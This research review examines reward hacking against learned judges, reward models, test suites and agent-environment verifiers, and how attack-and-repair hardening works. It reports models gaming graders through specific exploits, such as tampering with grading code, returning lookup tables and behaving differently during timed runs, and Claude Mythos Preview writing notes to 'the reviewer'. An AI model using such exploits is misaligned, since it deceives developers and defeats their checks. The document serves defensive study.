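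| New strings | No | 2.3 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| New strings | Yes (Master-RM) | 2.3 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 2.3 |

The extra examples stopped the known exploit from working at all but barely changed how often the new strings worked. Even so, the new strings fooled both judges far less often than they fooled the general-purpose models, most of which failed on more than 90% of questions. A search aimed directly at Master-RM might well find strings that fool it more often.

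### Retraining against a wider range of attacks

Master-RM's extra examples were all opening sentences, so a more varied set might protect a judge better. Li and colleagues tried this on Omni-Judge, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge mathematics. They first retrained it on a simple sample of the strings they had found. Its false positive rate on strings from the same source fell from 99.1% to zero. The retraining did not help on a separate set of strings, found with other families of models, where the rate went from 30.4% to 32.3%.

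They then sorted the strings into nine classes by how they worked and drew training examples from every class. This time the rate fell to 10.0% on the separate set and was 12.3% on 3,954 strings they discovered afterwards. The improvement came from the variety of the examples, since both versions drew on the same pool of strings.

The researchers also trained policies against a judge based on Qwen3-30B, ten times with the original and ten times with a hardened version. With the original judge, five runs on MATH and three on GSM8K collapsed into false positives, while none did with the hardened judge. These results are the best evidence here that retraining a learned grader can stop a policy from exploiting it. But reward hacking persisted when the team used a different policy with 7 billion parameters, and when it used a different judge.

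Bukharin and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models that give graded scores. They trained an attacking policy to produce answers that the target model scored high and a second reward model scored low. They found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, overrated answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Attacks on one model seldom worked on the others, so a flaw in one reward model is weak evidence about the flaws in another.

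For the repair, they trained smaller reward models of their own. They added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer beat an attack, retrained from scratch, and attacked again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more attack examples made the policies worse, possibly because the examples were too alike.

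The attack stopped working, but that doesn't show that the errors were gone. The search relies on a second reward model disagreeing with the first, so it cannot find answers that both overrate. A repaired model could therefore resist the attack and still have many errors that the second model shares.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a less successful repair. The researchers listed the behaviours that a policy had exploited during training, built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the policy's own answers, and retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000. Its average accuracy on test data hardly changed. When they trained a policy against it, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an independent benchmark rose and then fell, just as before. Most of the exploits were different from the original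 ones, as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument would lead us to expect, even though the new examples came from the distribution of answers in which the original exploits had appeared.

A repair made from one policy's answers may also hold only for similar policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested its repaired rewards on new policies trained from different random starting points, and they worked well in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. But in the blood-sugar simulation, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used in the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair, a limit that the vowel counter's test on random words doesn't need.

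Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and detect when it is being exploited. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one network to exploit a frozen reward model and a second, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits on others. Because the reward model doesn't change, its scores for ordinary answers can't get worse. But the auditor is also a learned grader, so it can make errors too.

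### How retraining compares with a code patch

A developer can check both kinds of repair by trying the old exploit again. This is easy for master keys, since each string needs only one run per question. If a judge rejects a string on all 5,000 questions in MATH, then by the rule of three its true acceptance rate on similar questions is below about 0.06% (3 in 5,000), with 95% confidence. But that result covers only the string tested. A programmer can read a rule that rejects every answer without a number and know that it blocks all ten master keys and any other string without a number. Nobody can yet reach a conclusion like that by reading a network's weights.

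A test result also applies only to the judge in the setup tested. Zhao and colleagues report that a judge called general-verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions. Li and colleagues tried the ten master keys on the same judge and question set and report that none worked. The two teams probably used different prompts or read the judge's output differently. A developer who changes either after a repair has to test the repair again.

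Retraining a learned grader can change the score of any answer, because every answer passes through the same weights. In practice the side effects have been small. Master-RM agreed with human verdicts about as well as the judge trained without the extra examples (0.90 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). It scored half a point lower on one benchmark for judges and nearly two points higher on a harder one. The overall benchmark score of Bukharin and colleagues' model rose slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0, although its score for ordinary chat fell from 97.2 to 96.1. Code patches can have side effects too. A stricter rule about answer format will reject some correct answers, and mathematics checkers written in code already reject many. Math-verify, one such checker, was right 67% of the time on a benchmark where Master-RM was right 94% of the time.

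Code fixes and retraining differ most clearly in how they handle new attacks. Retraining reliably removed exploits that resembled the training examples, but it protected much less against others, and sometimes not at all. Narrow code patches have the same weakness, but a programmer can sometimes make a structural fix and say in advance which exploits it blocks. After retraining, a developer has to test how far the protection extends.

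Developers can repair some errors in learned graders. They have reproduced particular errors, reduced them almost to zero and kept the graders accurate on ordinary answers. It remains uncertain whether many such repairs together would make a grader reliable overall.

### What would settle the matter

A direct comparison would use one task with exact answers, such as short mathematics problems, so that researchers know the true score. They would start with a written checker and a learned judge that accept wrong answers about equally often, and give two teams the same budget to find and repair exploits in each. New attackers would then search for exploits in both repaired graders directly, because testing only with strings that fooled other models underestimates how easily a grader can be exploited. New policies would also train against each grader from several random starting points, for much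 longer than any policy used in the repairs.

The researchers would need to record how often old exploits still work, how much effort it takes to find a new one, and how many verdicts on ordinary answers have changed. Li and colleagues recorded several of these, but only for learned judges. If finding a new exploit became harder at the same rate for the written checker and the learned judge after each repair, the judge's lack of a readable line of code would be only an inconvenience. If it became harder for the checker but not for the judge, their errors would differ in kind, even if retraining removed every exploit shown to the judge.

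## Written checks whose errors have no single location

A test suite can accept a wrong program even if every test in it is correct. The vowel counter's tests were all correct ("banana" does have three vowels), so the developer had no faulty line to edit. The lookup table passed because nobody had tested a word outside it. If many loopholes are like this, Lean's bugs are a poor guide to how easily developers can repair a written check.

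### Defects and omissions

A verifier has a *defect* if it mishandles an answer, for example by accepting a forged result, and an *omission* if it never tests something the task requires. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example of each. Both come from experiments that used evolution to repair faulty programs, changing the code at random and keeping the versions that scored best.

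In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. A programmer could repair this defect by making a missing file count as a failure. In the other experiment, researchers used evolution to repair a program that sorted numbers, and their tests checked whether its output was in order. Evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. The check on order worked, but no test checked that the numbers were still there.

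Ray's faulty code verifier had both a defect, because it counted printed text as a result, and an omission, because it ran only a few visible tests.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe omissions with sets. Let $B(P)$ be the behaviour that a task requires and $B(T)$ the behaviour that its tests check. A program that passes can still be wrong anywhere in

$$B(P) \setminus B(T)$$

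which means everything in the first set that is not in the second. One of their examples is a task that required a program to save compressed snapshots. The tests checked only that one snapshot was smaller than another, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code that cut off the end of the compressed data. The result was small enough to pass, but it was no longer a valid compressed file. A developer can repair this omission by decompressing the snapshot and checking its contents, but first has to notice that nobody has done so.

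### Three tests for a sorting function

Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and writes three tests. The list [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3], [5, 4] should become [4, 5], and an empty list should stay empty. Lookup tables pass, and so do at least four programs that look like real attempts. The developer can remove each of these with one more test:

| Wrong program | Added test that removes it |
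|---|---|
| Drops repeated numbers | [1, 2, 2] → [1, 2, 2] |
| Sweeps through the list once, swapping neighbours that are out of order | [3, 2, 1] → [1, 2, 3] |
| Compares numbers as text, so that 10 comes before 9 | [10, 9] → [9, 10] |
| Ignores minus signs when comparing numbers | [−2, 1] → [−2, 1] |

Each added test rules out only the program beside it, and the other three still pass. A program that sweeps through the list twice passes all seven tests. Two sweeps can sort any three numbers, but they turn [4, 3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3, 4]. If the developer adds that list, a program with three sweeps still passes, and it fails only on lists of five or more numbers. In general, $k$ sweeps sort every list of up to $k+1$ numbers and fail on some list of $k+2$. Each time the developer adds such a test with a list one number longer, passing takes one more sweep, so no finite number of tests rules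 out every such program.

An omission in a set of tests can let through a very large number of wrong behaviours. There are 27 lists of three numbers in which each number is 1, 2 or 3, so a program that takes and returns such lists can behave in $27^{27}$ different ways, only one of which is correct. Each test on a new input removes 26 out of every 27 remaining behaviours. After three tests, about $2 \times 10^{34}$ wrong behaviours still pass. After 26 tests, 26 wrong behaviours remain, and the 27th test removes them all. Most of these behaviours are arbitrary tables that no policy would be likely to write, so the count is a poor guide to how often a policy will exploit the gap.

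The developer can do much better by checking a rule than by listing examples. The output must be in order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For any input, exactly one list meets both conditions. The researchers whose program returned an empty list had checked only the first condition. Checking the second takes about one more line of code and catches every program that loses or adds numbers on a tested list.

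### How many wrong programs pass real tests

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured omissions in real software. They took 69 bugs from eight open-source applications and examined the fixes that two automatic repair programs could generate. For 24 of the bugs, the possible fixes included one to four correct ones. In most of the applications, wrong fixes that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one.

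The exception was PHP, a programming language whose test suite was about ten times as large as any of the others. Its ratio was only tens to one, and for three bugs no wrong fix passed. This suggests that more tests help a great deal but still let some wrong fixes pass, although the evidence is a comparison of different applications, not an experiment. Allowing the repair programs to consider more kinds of fix often made them find fewer correct ones, partly because they first came across a wrong fix that passed. A language model can write a much wider range of fixes than these programs could, but it doesn't choose among them blindly, so the ratios may be very different for a trained policy.

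Yao and colleagues collected 4,487 attempts by recent models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent read the task and the submitted code, then wrote tests for requirements that the code seemed to miss. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. If the attempt failed a kept test, a second agent decided whether the task required the tested behaviour. The process rejected 34.4% of the attempts. On DeepSWE, whose developers wrote its tests by hand to avoid weak ones, it rejected 43.5%.

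Most of these omissions were hard to find by reading the tests. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues had an agent study each task and add tests before seeing any attempts. These tests caught only 13.4% of the attempts that the full process had rejected. When the agent also examined up to three attempts per task and its tests were reused on all the others, they caught 72.4%. But about half of the attempts that the reused tests rejected had passed the full process, often because the new tests required something that the task had left unclear.

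### Wrong fixes that earned a reward

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, which first appeared in June 2026, examines training data as well as benchmarks, which measure finished models. The SWE-smith project had trained a coding agent on 5,016 attempts at fixing bugs, and had released them all. It had selected these attempts because they passed their tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

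The audit ran 873 of these attempts alongside the reference fixes, using inputs chosen by a language model. In 169 cases (19.4%), the two gave different results on an input that the task described. Two correct programs can also differ, because they may format their output differently or draw different random numbers. A reviewing model labeled 60 of the 169 attempts wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model labeled 56 of those 60 wrong, along with another 32. Of the 873 attempts, both models therefore labeled 6.4% wrong, and at least one labeled 92 (10.5%) wrong. No human checked either model's labels.

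Some of the wrong fixes look like honest mistakes, such as a program that loaded only 400 of its 589 components. In Zhang's training runs on short Python tasks, such errors did not spread. Other wrong fixes were exploits, including one that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table.

A later version of the audit, published in November, extended the search and raised the number of wrong fixes to 324. For 290 of them, it produced a repair test that the reference fix passed and the wrong fix failed. For the remaining 34, no test met both conditions. In a second dataset, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the audit judged 9 of 384 sampled attempts (2.3%) to be wrong and found a working test for all nine. Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so code that left the bug untouched could earn the full reward.

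A developer can therefore usually repair an omission after seeing a wrong answer that exploits it, but repairing one doesn't show how many are left. SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The audit then gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 one attempt with the tests and one without them on each of 100 sampled tasks, and found a wrong solution that passed on 23 of them. One of these solutions was a table of the 16 database queries that the tests used.

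The number of omissions found also depends on who searches for them. On 49 tasks from an older benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 found a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of tasks. With the same prompt and tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one on 57.8%. Both models could see part of the reference fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%.

People may also disagree about what counts as an omission, whereas nobody would argue about whether deleting the answer files should earn a perfect score. The audit ran 1,344 passing attempts from DeepSWE's public leaderboard and found that 542 of them, or 40%, differed from the reference on a stated requirement. After several rounds of review by models, it counted 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, while Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% on the same benchmark. The two teams examined different attempts, so the figures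 aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from different standards for which differences matter.

### One change that closes a whole class

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a broad omission in a verifier that one change largely fixed. Each of the 1,000 puzzles describes some trains and labels each one as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", and write it in a logic programming language. The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. Some models listed the labels instead of finding a rule (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on). The verifier accepted these lists because every label was correct, even though a list can't classify a new train.

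The stricter check gives every train and car a new name, keeps their colours and other properties, and applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list fails because there is no longer a train called "train 0". GPT-5 also produced a disguised list, which had the form of a rule but worked by naming particular cars. Renaming catches this and any other answer that depends on the names, even one no developer has seen before.

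A few OpenAI models accounted for most of the shortcuts. GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 368 puzzles and the full GPT-5 on 4. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and 83 at the highest. Of those 83, 59 were on the hardest quarter of the puzzles. This fits the expectation that exploits make up a larger share of successes on nearly impossible tasks, because there are few honest solutions.

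Older models such as GPT-4o took no shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. Such training is not enough to produce the behaviour, because two of the Olmo 3 models had it and took no shortcuts. *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a page of results for more models, lists no shortcuts for 30 of its 56 entries, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's o3-mini took 140.

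A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the stricter check. They scored both copies on both checks, with a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250, then separated and ended about 3.5 points apart. The other copy's scores stayed almost equal. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference is large and the explanation is simple.

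Even the stricter check has an omission. A model could describe each eastbound train in full, without naming it, and join the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, this answer passes both checks, although it is hardly more general than a list. Comparing the two scores would not reveal it. A puzzle creator who knows the true rule could catch most such answers by testing them on new trains.

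### Tests of a kind that nobody wrote

SpecBench, the benchmark behind the lookup-table compiler example, measures omissions in larger programs. Its visible tests try each feature separately, and its hidden tests combine features as the written specification requires. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passes. Among the runs with the widest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length was only a rough predictor.

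Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program joined tables, grouped rows and filtered groups in separate pieces of code that didn't share information about columns. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores on SpecBench therefore reflects poor engineering as well as cheating. In both cases, a program passes every visible test without meeting the specification.

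Zhao and colleagues then added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database task, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can build the right program but lacks the feedback to do so, and can widen the gap when the agent finds the combinations too difficult.

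Another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes a standard suite of more than 900 test programs but passed only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all its failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected. For example, it accepted a program that gave three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so adding 900 more valid programs would not have exposed the problem, but adding a single invalid one might have.

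### When adding tests converges

Suppose a program is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that a developer might draw at random. It passes $N$ independent tests with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With 1,000 tests, a sorting function that is wrong on 1% of lists passes all of them about once in 23,000 tries. One that is wrong on a single list in 10,000 passes about 90% of the time. Adding tests steadily lowers the error rate that a passing program can have on inputs like those in the tests. To use this method, a developer needs a way to check the answer for any input, such as the rule about order and contents for sorting. The inputs must also cover everything that matters. If the random lists contain only positive numbers, a program that ignores minus signs has an $\varepsilon$ of zero and will pass any number of tests.

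Test suites have another advantage over learned graders. If a program must pass every test, adding a test can only shrink the set of programs that pass, so it cannot undo an earlier repair. Retraining a reward model may undo earlier repairs, because it can raise the score of any answer, including one it used to score low.

Omissions, though, seem to arise more like the errors of learned reward models than like ordinary bugs. A reward model's training pairs constrain its scores only on the answers they contain, and tests constrain a program only on the inputs they include. Both kinds of error come from examples that nobody collected, and people usually find these errors by looking at new answers.

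The added tests also have to be correct. In the June audit, a language model wrote repair tests, and the reference solution failed 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result. A developer who used such a test would reject correct work. Running each new test on the reference solution catches most such errors, but many tasks have no reference solution.

Developers can find some omissions mechanically when the answer has a fixed form. The audit took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran the graders on the results. Five graders accepted outputs they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table whose locations were all "not a number". Because a table has a limited number of columns, a developer can corrupt each in turn and check whether the grader rejects the result.

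Nobody can make a list like that for requirements that experts have never written down. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used an evolutionary algorithm to search for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists gave up on the project.

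## What repeated attack and repair achieves

The physicists searching for carbon structures gave up after one repair, so nobody knows whether a few more would have been enough. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about the broader question of whether a program's flaws start to run out as people keep finding and fixing them.

### The older question in software security

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented in 2004, described what running out would look like. Suppose a program ships with $N$ flaws and searchers are equally likely to find any that remain. The expected number they find per month is then

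$$\text{rate} = N b\, e^{-bt}$$

where $t$ is the number of months since release and $b$ sets how quickly searchers work through the remaining flaws. Each fix makes the next flaw slower to appear. If the stock is so large that fixes barely reduce it, the rate stays flat. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a flat rate.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), got a more hopeful answer from better data. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced 140 flaws back to the versions that introduced them. Of the flaws already present in 1998, people reported 58 in the first half of the study's seven and a half years and 28 in the second half. By fitting a model to the dates, Ozment and Schechter estimated that searchers had found 67.6% of those flaws. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve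 with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer.

A falling rate can also mean that fewer people are searching, and Ozment and Schechter had no measure of effort. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Firefox's maker Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it had begun searching with AI models. The bugs were not new, and one was 20 years old. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one release, and that an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 two releases later. The steady rate in 2025 reflected how hard people had been searching rather than how many bugs were left.

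Mozilla nevertheless concludes that "the defects are finite" and that developers can now find them all. It argues that programmers built Firefox in parts that people can understand, and that the model found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It also warns that code could stop being understandable to people as AI writes more of it. Willison's monthly figures stop in April, so they don't show whether the rate has fallen since.

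Others doubt that anyone could ever list every flaw. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives theoretical reasons to think this is impossible. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) argues that the number of flaws is infinite, but adds that fewer than 6% of known ones are ever exploited. On this view, the number of remaining flaws matters less than how easily an attacker can discover them.

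*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was safe only because expert attackers had better uses for their time. Many verifiers probably had the same protection. They lost it when developers began training policies against them, because a policy may attempt the same task thousands of times.

### An automatic loop of attack and repair

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an October 2026 study by Chong Zeng and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether verifier loopholes run out. Hardening means repeatedly attacking a verifier and repairing the loopholes those attacks exploit. The researchers wanted to know whether a weaker model could harden verifiers well enough to resist stronger models, since developers always have to prepare tasks for models that don't exist yet.

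They began with the audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works at a computer terminal. Three leading models, which could not read the verifiers, were told to pass each task without doing the work. The models passed 4,848 times, and a judging model classed 75% of those passes as cheating, spread over 409 tasks. People checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

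Many tasks had several independent loopholes. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display that reported three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that looked like the display, or by replacing the tool that reports resolutions.

The repair process starts with a structural fix called separation. In the original tasks, the verifier ran on the same machine the agent had used, so the agent could tamper with the software that would grade it. The new system runs the reference solution once, records which files the solution changes, and lists the files that count as the agent's output. It then copies only those files to a clean machine and runs the verifier there.

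After that, a model repeatedly attacks the verifier and repairs it. For the terminal tasks this was GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models:

1. An attacker reads the verifier's code and gets three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. A judge confirms that any success is really cheating.
2. A fixer studies the successful attack and changes the verifier, the agent's machine or the list of files to copy.
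3. A reviewer rejects the change if it removes a real check or alters what the task requires.
4. The system replays a collection of known honest solutions, all of which must still pass.
5. A new agent, with no access to the verifier or the reference solution, attempts the task honestly and must pass.

Steps 3 to 5 validate the change. If it fails any of them, the fixer tries again with an explanation of what went wrong. The next attack targets the repaired verifier. The process continues for up to 15 rounds but can end sooner if the attacker fails all three attempts in a round.

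The researchers then tested the results with stronger models that had played no part in the repairs. They used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a popular set of terminal tasks, all of which Luna had been able both to solve honestly and to hack. Each model made three attempts per task under each condition. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that earned the target score, for Claude Opus 5:

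| Condition | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacker has descriptions of eight known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacker can read the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation stopped most of the known exploits, because nearly all of them worked by tampering with the grading software. It did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the verifier, because that attacker could look for weaknesses in what the verifier checked. The repairs helped against all three kinds of attacker, but the one who could read the verifier still succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time.

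The weaker model did protect against stronger ones. After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks succeeded 49.3% of the time when it could read the verifier, down from 82.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's succeeded 40.2% of the time, down from 83.3%. The repairs were also cheap, at an estimated $1.45 per task in model fees, excluding some of the judging and review.

Letting Luna read the verifier was essential. The same process with a Luna attacker that couldn't read it left Opus 5's success rate with access to the code at 91.2%, hardly lower than after separation alone. Written checks can be read, unlike learned graders, and this therefore helps a machine find their loopholes as well as helping a programmer repair them.

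### Reading the curve

If loopholes run out, success rates should keep falling as the rounds go on. The researchers tested the verifiers with Opus 5 at five points:

| Rounds of repair | No hints | Can read the verifier | Average fall per round, reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separation only) | 30.1% | 96.1% | |
| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 9.7 points |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 1.2 points |
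| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 0.8 points |

More than half of the total improvement against an attacker with the code came in the first two rounds. Progress was much slower after that, and the last five rounds cut the attacker's success rate by about 6% of its value. At that pace, halving the rate would take nearly 60 more rounds. Each figure is based on only 306 attempts, so chance could explain much of the fall between rounds 10 and 15.

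Repair may be removing many loopholes even if this curve seems to level off well above zero, because the success rate is a poor measure of how many remain. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each loophole in an attempt, independently of the others. It will succeed 97% of the time against a verifier with five loopholes, 75% with two, and 50% with one. Going from five loopholes to two would then lower the success rate by only 22 points, about as much as it fell in the first two rounds. The success rate would be almost the same with 50 loopholes as with five.

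The slowdown may also occur because the attacker can't find the remaining loopholes. Once Luna fails three times in a row against a repaired verifier, the process can stop, leaving that verifier unchanged in later rounds. After the final repairs, at least one of Opus 5's three attempts with the code still succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks, so a loop run by Opus 5 might have kept improving these verifiers. The curve is good evidence that 15 rounds with a weak attacker don't exhaust the loopholes, but it gives little evidence about whether 100 rounds with a strong attacker would.

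Successive rounds worked better than a single large repair. The researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier, then had the fixer address them all at once. After this single repair, with validation, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time when it could read the code. One reason is that a repair can depend on something the attacker also controls. On one task, the single repair added new tests but ran them using a helper function that submitted code could alter. Repeated attacks exposed this dependence, and the fixer removed it. However, the single repair cost only about a sixth as much, so some of the difference may come from the amount of work done.

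### Why a speed test looked safe

The sharpest contrast in the study comes from KernelBench, whose tasks ask for a faster version of a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The verifier checks that the output is correct and measures the speed. An attack counted as successful if it made a program appear at least ten times as fast as the original through some form of cheating. On 53 of these tasks, Opus 5 did as follows:

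| Attacker | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Descriptions of known exploits | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Can read the verifier | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |

The first two rows alone would mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved. Separation included timing the submitted program from outside, so the program could not alter the timer. But a speed test has to run the submitted code, however carefully that code is isolated, and an attacker who knows what the verifier measures can write a program that behaves well only in those respects.

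One task, to find a faster way to average a large table of numbers, went through five repairs. The first attacks interfered with the stored correct answers and the reference program, so the fixer moved these out of reach. Later attacks gave correct answers during correctness checks and wrong ones that were faster to compute during speed tests. The fixer made the verifier check every timed answer. The attacker then calculated one correct answer and kept reusing it, because every timed run had the same input. After the fixer arranged for new inputs each time, the attacking model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, failed three times and the process classed the verifier as robust. Opus 5 still beat it by doing the calculation on a different processor, which the timer did not measure.

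The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. No hint-free attack succeeded in about 159 attempts, but that result would be fairly likely even if each attempt had a 1% chance of success. A policy in training makes enough attempts to find an exploit that common. Unlike the attackers in the last row, it usually can't read the verifier, but it learns from its scores which tricks work.

### What repairs cost honest solutions

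A fixer under pressure to stop attacks may make the task impossible. Without the three validation checks, the same process on Terminal Bench further reduced the success rate of an Opus 5 attacker with the code, to 57.5% instead of 63.1%. But honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% with the checks. Most of that decline had happened by the second round, when the honest pass rate was 74.8%.

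Removing the checks one at a time did much less harm. Without the replay of old solutions, honest attempts passed 87.6% of the time. When either of the other two checks was removed instead, the rate stayed above 91%. The checks seem to overlap, with one catching most of what another misses. Still, a fixed collection of old solutions can be too narrow. In a task to build a command-line image classifier, the fixer shortened the list of files to copy, and all 11 known solutions still passed. The new agent then wrote a correct solution, which failed because it needed a file that was not on the list. The fixer added the file and kept the rest of its repair.

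On SETA, a larger set of automatically generated tasks, the honest pass rate fell even with validation, from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It isn't clear how much of this drop comes from repaired verifiers rejecting correct answers. The study counted an honest attempt as successful whenever the verifier passed it, so some of the lost passes could be wrong answers that the original verifier had accepted.

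The researchers left training a model on the repaired verifiers to future work, so these success rates are limited evidence about reward hacking. Their attackers were told to cheat, unlike most policies in training. But a policy needs only one exploit that it can repeat, because GRPO will make a cheat more common if it passes where honest attempts usually fail. The share of tasks with any working exploit may therefore matter more in training than the share of attacks that succeed. With access to the code, Opus 5 still beat 71.6% of the Terminal Bench verifiers at least once.

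### A production record

Anthropic has tried to keep loopholes out of its training environments, each of which consists of a task, the machine it runs on and a grader. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also piling caveats onto its answers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a version of the model that had not yet learned these habits.

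The rollback shows a problem that the hardening study doesn't measure. Repairing a grader stops it from rewarding an exploit again, but the trained model keeps what it learned. If training on the repaired environments doesn't remove the habit, the developer has to discard work or train against the habit directly.

By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It reviewed every environment automatically, but a person had to decide about each one flagged, and staff couldn't filter or fix reward hacks and faulty configurations as fast as they appeared. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system around a fixed specification. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to training only after repairing them.

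That figure isn't directly comparable to the 22% of tasks that the audit found exploitable. Anthropic's flags covered broken tasks and faulty configurations as well as reward hacking, while the audit used models that were trying to cheat. But both figures suggest that faulty environments are common even in collections that people have already checked.

The freeze also helps to distinguish running out of loopholes in a fixed set of environments from running out of them overall. The loopholes in any fixed set might be exhaustible while the total keeps rising. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 environments a month, 100 of them faulty, and staff can repair 80 a month. Even if every repair is perfect and permanent, the number of faulty environments grows by 20 a month. If the developer stops adding environments, staff can clear a backlog of 240 in three months. OpenBSD had the same problem on a smaller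 scale, since 53 of the 140 flaws that Ozment and Schechter counted came with code added after the study began.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. The automatic review missed other flawed environments. In an October assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove bad environments.

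Anthropic suspects that its spring repairs prevented worse behaviour, and points for comparison to a model it deliberately trained on exploitable environments. But the company is describing its own work, and it gives no figures for how many loopholes existed before and after the freeze. Its account of the difficulties is more convincing, because a company has less reason to exaggerate them.

### Patches and structural fixes

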